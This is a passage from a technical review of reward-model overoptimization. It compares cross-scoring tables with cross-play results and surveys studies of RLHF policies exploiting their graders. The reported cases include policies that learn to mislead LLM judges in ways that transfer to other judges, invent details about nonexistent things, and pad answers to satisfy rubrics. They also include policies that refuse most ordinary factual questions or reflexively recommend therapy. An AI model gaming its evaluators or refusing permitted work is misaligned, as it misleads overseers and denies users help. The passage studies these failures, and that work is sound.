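In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$, though a plain logarithm fit almost as well. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by selecting or reweighting sampled answers rather than training a policy, and their gold reward again came from a large reward model, not human judgement.

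Gold reward does not always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that in best-of-$n$ sampling the true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) links the shape to the scorer's largest errors. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, sampling more answers keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough, an extremely high score mostly indicates a large error, and the selected answer ends up no better than a random one.

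Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. With so few answers per prompt, the result doesn't rule out declines in larger searches.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama models against proxies from the same two families, with a KL penalty. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward levelled off, and by the end of training 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which would fit with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping, since a run that stops near the peak never reaches the decline. Requiring a fall in quality is therefore too strict a test for exploitation,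 because a policy can gain a good deal of undeserved score while its answers merely stop improving.

### Did the policy earn its score?

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes what amounts to a lever game for one player and a reward model. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1, and levers 2 and 3 give nothing. The reward model learns from comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but the data compare lever 1 with lever 2 a thousand times and with lever 3 only once. That single comparison favours lever 3 with probability 0.27. If it does, nothing else in the data contradicts it, so the best fit scores lever 3 infinitely higher than lever 1. A policy that maximises the score then pulls lever 3 and gets no reward.

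With finite scores, the same kind of mistake produces the rise and fall. Suppose the reward model gives the three levers 1, 0 and 3, and the reference policy pulls them 50%, 49% and 1% of the time. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty then gives these results:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
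| 1/2 | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 2.76 | 0.11 |

Mild training mostly shifts probability from lever 2 to lever 1, since both are common and the reward model ranks them correctly. Stronger training makes the rare lever 3 common because the reward model scores it too high, and the harm from that error then outweighs the gain from the shift to lever 1.

In both lever games, a learner settles on a particular lever for an arbitrary reason. But the self-play pair on lever 7 earns a real point in every game they play together, while the single player on lever 3 earns none, even when the original reward model gives it a score of 3. Reuniting the pair after a separation would fully restore their success, but bringing back the original reward model would restore only the single player's high score.

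Wang and colleagues' experiment shows the same thing with language models. They asked the trained models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, companies and other things. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so much less often, but they left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The two scorers therefore produced different habits, much as separate runs of self-play settle on different levers. But neither habit would become good under a different scorer. An invented answer about a nonexistent law misleads the reader whichever reward model the policy trained with.

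Exploitation can also leave quality unchanged. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports that one change to a model's instructions raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects than before. Some reward model errors are harmless, however. Wahi points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its scores still selects the best answers.

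### Several good answers

A prompt can have several equally good answers, just as the lever game has nine equally good levers. Suppose a user asks for a proof, and a geometric one would serve as well as an algebraic one. One policy learns to give the geometric proof and another the algebraic one. Both policies succeed, because each gives its user a correct proof and neither has to match what the other would have written.

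The difference also shows up when policies are mixed. Any mixture of best policies is also a best policy in a one-player problem, but not always in a game where players must match choices and each mixes independently. A policy that tosses a coin between the two proofs is as good as either original policy. If the two lever players each toss their own coin between lever 2 and lever 7, they match only half the time and earn 0.5 on average, although either lever is optimal for a team that agrees on it.

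In theory, the KL penalty removes the tie. For a given reward model, reference policy and penalty, there is exactly one optimal policy, and it divides its probability between the two proofs in proportion to how likely each was under the reference policy. Real training runs stop short of that optimum and can still produce different policies, but such differences don't indicate a failure.

Different choices by two models would matter if their outputs had to fit together, for instance if each model wrote half of a program and the halves had to use the same file format. The outcome would then depend on their joint action, so each model would be the other's partner, while the reward model would still be only a scorer.

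### Overfitting to a fixed partner

People often describe both failures as overfitting. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization by what the two diverging numbers measure. In overfitting, both measure the same task on different data, such as accuracy on training examples and on new ones, whereas in overoptimization one measures the proxy and the other the real goal.

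Overfitting and exploiting a reward model are not entirely separate failures. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is performance on a limited sample. One failure can also cause the other. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the reward model overfits by drawing an extreme conclusion from a single comparison, and the policy then optimizes the faulty score. Calling the whole process "overfitting" obscures which part overfitted.

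An agent that has adapted to one partner has overfit in the usual sense. The partners it might meet are like the data, and it trained on a sample of one. A new partner is a test case, scored by the same game reward used in training.

Similar reasoning applies to reward models. Developers could have fitted many reward models to the same task, using other comparisons or other base models, but the policy trained on only one. If the policy's score falls when a different reward model grades the same answers (cross-scoring), the policy has overfitted to the scorer it trained with. The comparison with a fixed partner therefore holds, but only for private errors, the mistakes peculiar to one reward model. The Qwen proxy's bias toward invented details was partly a private error. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy scored these details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty,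 while the Llama proxy gave them no advantage in the Qwen model's answers.

The analogy also fails when there is no separate scorer. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on preference comparisons without fitting a reward model. Lambert notes that these methods are still prone to overoptimization, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods. In these cases the policy can't have grown too used to a partner, because no component of training could count as one. Its errors come from the comparisons and from what it infers from them.

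Shared errors don't fit the comparison either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both proxies scored answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion about as highly as answers that didn't, although the gold reward for the answers that repeated it was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training didn't make such answers more common, since neither proxy scored them higher. But if a policy did repeat users' mistakes more often, its score would hardly change when one proxy replaced the other, even though its answers would be worse.

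## What does a table of policies scored by other reward models measure?

Cross-scoring results fit into the same kind of square table as cross-play results. Suppose developers fit several reward models for the same task, train one policy against each, and then have every reward model score every policy's answers. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_j(x,y)\big],$$

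the mean score that reward model $j$ gives to the policy trained on reward model $i$. The diagonal holds each policy's score from its own reward model. In the cross-play table, the matching entry is $X(i,j)=J(\pi_1^i,\pi_2^j)$, the team's expected reward when the first agent comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. In both tables, the gap is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells.

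Moving along a row of the cross-play table changes the partner, whose actions affect what happens in the game. In the cross-scoring table, the answers stay the same along a row and only the reward model scoring them changes. The true quality of those answers is therefore the same in every column, but the table contains only the reward models' scores.

### Three pairs of lever players

Take a smaller version of the lever game of Hu and colleagues, with three levers that pay 1 point and a fourth that pays 0.9. As before, the team gets nothing unless both players pull the same lever. Three self-play runs each settle on a different full-value lever:

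| First agent | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From run 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From run 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gap is 1, the largest possible in this game, because every agent depends completely on its own partner. If the designers use a training method that leads every run to the fourth lever, the table becomes:

| First agent | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
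|---|---|---|---|
| From run 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| From run 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| From run 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each pair that trained together now earns slightly less, and each pair of strangers earns 0.9 instead of nothing. As Wolski and colleagues put it, zero-shot coordination aims to find algorithms that maximise the average cross-play score, which is the score strangers earn together. The cells off the diagonal therefore directly measure what the designers want. The gap is only a diagnostic, because agents that pulled levers at random would average 0.24 in every cell and also produce no gap. Wolski and colleagues guarded against this by discarding 11 of their 22 implementations, whose agents scored too low even with their own partners.

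Researchers made such tables before the term "cross-play" became common. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the gap as a share of the diagonal average. In a simulated game of laser tag, pairs that trained together averaged 30.44 points and pairs from separate runs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, where the agents could see less of the game, the loss was 72%. It was only 0.3% in an apple-collecting game and 2.2% in one where both agents had to reach a destination, presumably because those games required little coordination. A small gap in the rewards agents actually earn can thus mean either that the runs share a convention or that the game doesn't need one.

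They are real only for the pairs in the table, though. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) paired 30 Hanabi agents in all 900 combinations and estimated how often each new partner would choose the same action as the agent's training partner. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlation 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the training method). A high cross-play score may therefore show that the partners are alike, and the agent could still fail with a different kind of partner.

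Designers can even create the likeness by agreement. Treutlein and colleagues show that Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, sometimes leaves several equally good policies that don't work together. If all designers adopt the same arbitrary rule for choosing among them, cross-play scores rise, but an agent whose designer didn't know the rule wouldn't benefit. Treutlein and colleagues therefore suggest letting designers agree only on an algorithm's high-level ideas, not on random seeds, parameters or code.

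### Drivers that work with other drivers

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* contains a real example of a table with high scores and no gap. In the main experiment, simulated drivers first learned to imitate human driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right. They then practised by self-play on a map of Singapore, where traffic keeps left, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Self-play raised the share of drivers who reached their destination from 42% to around 90%.

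The cross-play test paired five training runs in all 25 combinations and repeated this at 19 points during training. At the point with the highest success rate, drivers reached their destination 94.3% of the time, whether their partners came from their own run or from other runs. The test also covered two other transfers, from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, which brought the total to 48 points. The averages for same-run and other-run partners never differed by more than half a percentage point.

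These results show the same pattern as the table full of 0.9s. Each cell records whether simulated cars arrived, so high numbers mean success by the simulator's measure. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* attributes the lack of a gap to the human-like policy that every run started from and stayed close to. That is plausible, but every driver in the cross-play test started from that policy, so the test can't show how much it mattered.

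A separate test replaced the surrounding drivers with recordings of human traffic. Drivers from the five runs, which drive well together, succeeded less often in this traffic, though still much more often than drivers who hadn't practised on the new map. Success may have fallen because the drivers had learned to merge and give way on the assumption that others would do the same, or because recorded cars never react, which would make merging harder for any driver.

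### Three reward models and a missing column

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. Answer A is worth 6 to the user, and B1, B2 and B3 are worth 3 each. Three reward models score every answer correctly, except that reward model 1 gives B1 an 8, reward model 2 gives B2 an 8, and reward model 3 gives B3 an 8. Each policy learns to give the answer its own reward model scores highest.

| Policy (its answer) | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | True value |
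|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1 (B1) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on 2 (B2) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on 3 (B3) | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The gap of 5 shows that each policy depends on its own scorer, just as the lever players depend on their own partners. In this example, the off-diagonal cells also equal the true value. A policy that always gave answer A would get 6 from all three reward models, so a developer who ranked policies by scores from reward models the policies hadn't trained on would correctly pick it.

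Now add an answer S, which is worth only 2 but which every reward model scores at 9. All three policies switch to it.

| Policy (its answer) | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1 (S) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Trained on 2 (S) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Trained on 3 (S) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The gap has disappeared and every score off the diagonal has tripled, but the answers have got worse. The policy that gives A still gets 6 from all three reward models, so it now scores lower than policies whose answers are worth a third as much. Averaging the three scores would have ranked A above the B answers, but it still ranks S above A.

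Splitting each score into three parts shows why. Let $V_i$ be the true value of policy $i$'s answers, $E_i$ the error that all the reward models share on those answers, and $P_{ij}$ the private error of reward model $j$. Then

$$M(i,j)=V_i+E_i+P_{ij}, \qquad M(i,i)-M(i,j)=P_{ii}-P_{ij}.$$

For the policy that gives B1, the diagonal score is 3 + 0 + 5 (true value, shared error and private error), and the others are 3 + 0 + 0. For a policy that gives S, every score is 2 + 7 + 0. Subtracting one cell in a row from another removes the true value and the shared error, so the gap measures only private errors. The cells contain the true value and the shared error only as a sum. An excellent answer correctly scored at 9 would produce the same row as S, so no calculation on the table could tell them apart.

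A gap means much the same in both tables, namely that the policy depends on the component it trained with. If the game's reward is the designers' actual goal, a cross-play cell has no error terms, so high scores without a gap mean that the teams succeeded. In a cross-scoring table, high scores without a gap can come from good answers or from an error the reward models share.

Some reward models do share errors of this kind. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer, using reward models that score camera images. The rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 percentage points with one reward model and 11.6 with another, but by only 1.6 when the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task. Neither reward model could be relied on to expose the other's mistake, but Luo and colleagues could count the failures because the simulator records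 which drawer moved.

Adding more scorers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose between pairs of answers for which the better one was known. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\rho = 0.21$. The number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

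which comes to about 3.5 for the ten judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Choosing better judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

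A column from outside the set of scorers, such as human ratings, can reveal an error the scorers share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues compared language-model judges with people who rated answers in Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.356 between two judges and 0.357 between two people, so the judges looked as consistent as the people. But the correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.207. On whether an answer met checkable requirements of the task, that correlation rose to 0.418, close to the 0.474 between two people. Agreement between judges is therefore weakest as evidence for the subjective qualities that are also hardest to check in other ways.

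Gao and colleagues' gold reward is also a column of true values, but only because the gold reward model labelled the proxies' training data, so its scores were correct by definition. In ordinary use, a larger reward model would be one more column and might share the others' errors.

### Putting the columns on one scale

The cells of a cross-play table all use the same game reward, so they are directly comparable. In a cross-scoring table, each reward model has its own zero point and unit.

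The zero point is arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that it can even vary from prompt to prompt. If reward model 2 in the table of B answers scored everything 10 points higher, the first row would change from 8, 3, 3 to 8, 13, 3. The policy would then seem to do best under a reward model it wasn't trained against, although no reward model's ranking of the answers had changed.

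The gap for the whole table would still be 5. Adding 10 to a column raises one of the three diagonal cells and two of the six others, so both averages go up by 3.3. The increases cancel in a table of any size, provided that it is complete and every policy answers the same prompts, but they don't cancel within a single row or cell.

Gao and colleagues dealt with the problem by shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's answers averaged zero. Each cell then gives the policy's improvement over its starting point, according to that reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues made the correction while fitting the reward models, by adding a small penalty on $\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$ that pushes the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. They needed a common zero point for every prompt to combine several reward models' scores for a single answer, for example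 by taking the median.

The unit is harder to align. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model by fixing the amount of noise in people's judgements at one. A point of reward therefore measures how consistently people chose. If 73% of the people in one dataset prefer one answer to another, the fitted scores differ by one point. If a more careful group prefers the same answer 88% of the time, the scores differ by two points. Unlike adding a constant, changing the unit changes the gap. Doubling reward model 1's scores in the table of B answers would raise the gap from 5 to 6.7.

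Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies for a related reason. The gold reward model always marked the answer it scored higher as preferred, however small the lead, so the labels didn't show how close each comparison was. A simpler solution is to report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained policy's answer outscores the starting policy's. Eisenstein and colleagues report one alongside average rewards. A win rate doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the scores, but it doesn't show how large the lead is.

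Language-model judges that grade on a fixed scale can still differ in how lenient they are. This complicates research on whether such judges favour their own answers, which uses similar tables with the judge's own work on the diagonal. The usual solution is to describe each cell as a sum,

$$M(i,j)=\mu+a_i+b_j+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ depends on whose answers they are, $b_j$ is the judge's leniency, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well 25 models support people in a crisis, one of the three judges, Llama 4 Maverick, seemed to favour its own answers. It turned out to be generous to everyone, with a leniency of +0.075 compared with −0.059 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once the analysis allowed for this, its score for its own answers was 0.009 lower than expected.

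Comparing cells within one column avoids the problem of leniency, but differences between the cells can still arise because some policies give better answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose elements for a story and then grade all the selections on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then controlled for quality and severity and left out two judges that, on every criterion, put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The remaining preference for a judge's own work averaged 0.003 points. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) handles uneven quality by comparing judges only on the same answer, which is possible because every judge sees every answer.

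None of these corrections recovers the true value, because $a_i$ describes the quality of the answers as the judges see it, including any error they share. In the table where every score is 9, all the remainders are zero and the three policies look equally good.

### What a low score can mean

A low score off the diagonal suggests that a policy exploited its own reward model, but the other reward models may be wrong instead. Suppose a policy gives answer A, its own reward model correctly scores it at 6, and the other two wrongly score it at 1. The difference $P_{ii}-P_{ij}$ is 5, the same as for the policy that gives B1, so we can't tell from it whether a policy's own reward model scores 5 points too high or the others score 5 points too low. A developer who took the difference as proof of exploitation would reject the policy with the best answer.

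Different judges sometimes share a tendency to score too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are built to grade against a rubric. Both kinds gave lower grades than human raters, and the language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors. The judges may have applied the rubric too literally or tended to avoid top grades, but the data couldn't distinguish between these and other explanations.

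It is also possible that neither reward model is wrong, and that a low score means the answers suit one group of people better than another. In the cross-scoring test in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the reward model that steered the answers and the one that graded them were trained on different people's preferences. The paper measured how much the reward models differed by comparing their rankings of answers to 300 prompts, and it attributes a smaller gain under one of the graders to a difference in preferences.

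A low cross-play score does show that the pair did badly, but it leaves a similar question about which agent is responsible. Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight runs of one implementation produced weak players. If every run is paired with every other, a few weak players lower many cells and can make the whole algorithm look worse than it is. The researchers therefore used each run in only one pairing per implementation when estimating the averages and their uncertainty. Weak players can also be recognised by their low scores with their own partners.

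The diagonal doesn't help in this way with reward models, because a policy that exploits its scorer scores highly there too. Someone has to judge the answers independently, and it makes sense to start with those on which the reward models disagree. But a check limited to disagreements would miss answer S, so it also has to include answers that every reward model scores highly.

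## What have experiments that swap the scorer found?

Cross-scoring experiments differ in how much the second scorer has in common with the first, which largely determines what it can detect.

### Two halves of one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic ran an early version of this experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained the policy on the first model's scores and used the second only to evaluate it, much as researchers hold back part of a dataset to check for overfitting. The reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

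In every run, the two reward models' scores rose together at first and then diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. In one set of runs, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained on small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

Bai and colleagues considered repeated human comparisons a more rigorous test, but these were slow and expensive. They also warned that their two reward models might fail in the same way. They reported that the people who compared answers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Both halves of the data would contain that preference, so a policy that learned to invent links could have raised both scores.

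Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier policies also recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They traced this partly to how they had collected data on harmful requests. People had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the reward models learned what to avoid but not what a good reply would look like. When such data is split, both halves lack that information.

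### Twenty-five reward models

Bai and colleagues' two reward models also shared their pretraining data. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned from a large body of text (pretraining), and developers then fit it to comparisons (fine-tuning). Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much a shared starting point matters. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes.

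On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally good. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Differences appeared when each reward model had to choose the best of many answers. The table shows the average scores of the chosen answers, from 64 summaries or 32 chatbot replies per prompt:

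| Scorer | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them, before selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| The reward model that chose the answer | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| One with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| One with different pretraining | 2.35 | 1.96 |

When scored by reward models with different pretraining, 76% of the gain remained for summaries and 81% for chatbot replies. With the same pretraining, about 89% remained in both tasks, so the measured shortfall was only about half as large. This supports Eisenstein and colleagues' suspicion that Bai and colleagues' test understated the problem.

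The confirmed share hardly depends on the number of answers. For summaries it is 76% whether the reward model chooses from two answers or from 64. Ordinary chance could produce this pattern. Suppose two reward models' scores follow bell curves with the same average $\mu$, the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$. If reward model $i$ chooses the answer $y^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_j(y^*)]-\mu=\rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_i(y^*)]-\mu\big).$$

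A correlation of 0.76 would therefore explain the result for summaries. Similarly, the highest scorer on one exam usually does somewhat worse on the next, because part of the first result was luck. So a gap in best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't by itself show that the search has found an unusual flaw in the reward model.

Reinforcement learning also moved the policy towards answers on which the reward models agreed less. The correlation between their scores fell during training, especially if the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had different pretraining.

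### Ensembles and shared habits

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, with either the same or different pretraining. A larger T5 reward model then compared the chosen answers with ordinary answers from the starting policy. These are the win rates for the largest reward models when the ensemble's score was the mean of its members' scores:

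| Reward used to choose the answer | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The benefit of varying pretraining within an ensemble could be much greater in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. In the chatbot task with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger model's average score for the resulting policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, the score fell only from 1.75 to 1.22.

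The larger T5 model had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those comparisons. Evaluation with PaLM 2 also favoured ensembles, but it revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

Some habits persisted even in policies trained on the best ensembles. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot replies in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in about half the replies, both for the policy trained on the ensemble and for policies trained on three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, leaving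 fewer details that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for close calls but not for answers far from anything in their training data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every model in the ensemble extended that preference to summaries much longer than any in the training data.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models that grade against rubrics, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical or science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but played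 no part in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

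$$\text{exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at check $t$ but didn't at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. $J_k(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a policy gains ten equally weighted credits and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

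| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Using a larger policy didn't help. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak grader in medicine again rose about 25 points from near 39%.

The rise in the rate of false new credits under the weak grader is more informative than its level, because answers vary from one check to the next and an imperfect grader will award some false new credits even to a policy that isn't exploiting it. The rate can also rise because genuine improvements become rarer, which seems to have been part of the cause. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising.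 HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar decline under the weak grader but not under the strong one.

How much exploitation remained under the strong grader is less clear. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong grader, the panel's members and the panel's unanimous verdicts all scored about 80 out of 100, so when the strong grader and the panel disagree, the panel isn't necessarily right. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison may not hold for answers from policies trained to satisfy a grader. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training configuration only once.

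The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong grader, but the two made similar kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Across 53,447 false credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that left something required unstated, and 29% to answers that made a related but different point. The strong grader is therefore a useful check because it makes fewer mistakes, not different kinds. A credit counted as false only if all three judges rejected it, so these figures leave out mistakes that the panel shared.

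### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three judges compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had become almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

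Replacing the grader could not have revealed this problem, because every grader would have applied the same rubric. Even a different rubric didn't fully reveal it. Training raised the policy's HealthBench score, but the judges without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly below the original model's (4.41 against 4.64 overall). These judges could be wrong too, since they were instructed to penalise padding and false claims and nobody checked their verdicts against human ones. Still, the trained policy's medical answers contained more incorrect claims in a separate count.

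Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second scorer. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the policy finds those answers without the rubric. As the difference shrinks, the policy is learning to meet the rubric without being shown it. This measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and showed when training with the weak grader had stopped helping. But it also depends on the rubric. With the strong grader, it kept improving to the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

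### Exploits that survive a swap

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious failure. They used GPT-OSS-120B to label data for smaller Qwen judges, then to grade the policies trained with those judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Fine-tuning brought the two kinds much closer in how well they agreed with the large judge on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects when used to train policies. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges showed the usual pattern, with their own judge's score rising while the large judge's score fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and the large one.

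When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that the policies had learned a systematic way to mislead the judges instead of helping the user, even though the large judge's instructions included a rule meant to prevent such answers. The same method also misled GPT-4.1, which had no role in training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, and ranked above much stronger models.

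The result shows that an exploit learned from a small judge can work on larger judges from another model family. It doesn't show that every company's judges would be misled, because the large judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. The large judge also wasn't a very independent check, since the reasoning judges had learned by imitating its reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses.

A replacement scorer can be used to detect an error in the original even when the two are almost identical. In a study of rubric-based training, Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They used the score without the bonus as the replacement, so the two scorers differed only in the added bias. In six of eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the gap between the scores showed when this began.

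Arena-Hard, an outside benchmark, was less reliable. A policy trained on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, against 33.3 for one trained without the bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may favour the same features. The near-copy was the better check because it lacked the one bias the policy was exploiting, but Wang and colleagues had to know about that bias already to build it.

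### Matching the reward model to the policy

A scorer that judges answers well can still be a poor one to train on. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of how accurately reward models pick the best answer, includes an experiment with 17 reward models and one policy, the open model Tulu 3. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table compares reward models built from versions of Tulu 3 with those built from Llama 3.1 Instruct. It leaves out deliberately poor reward models and those that came from a different set of training prompts.

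| Reward model built from | Accuracy on the benchmark | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best of 16 answers |
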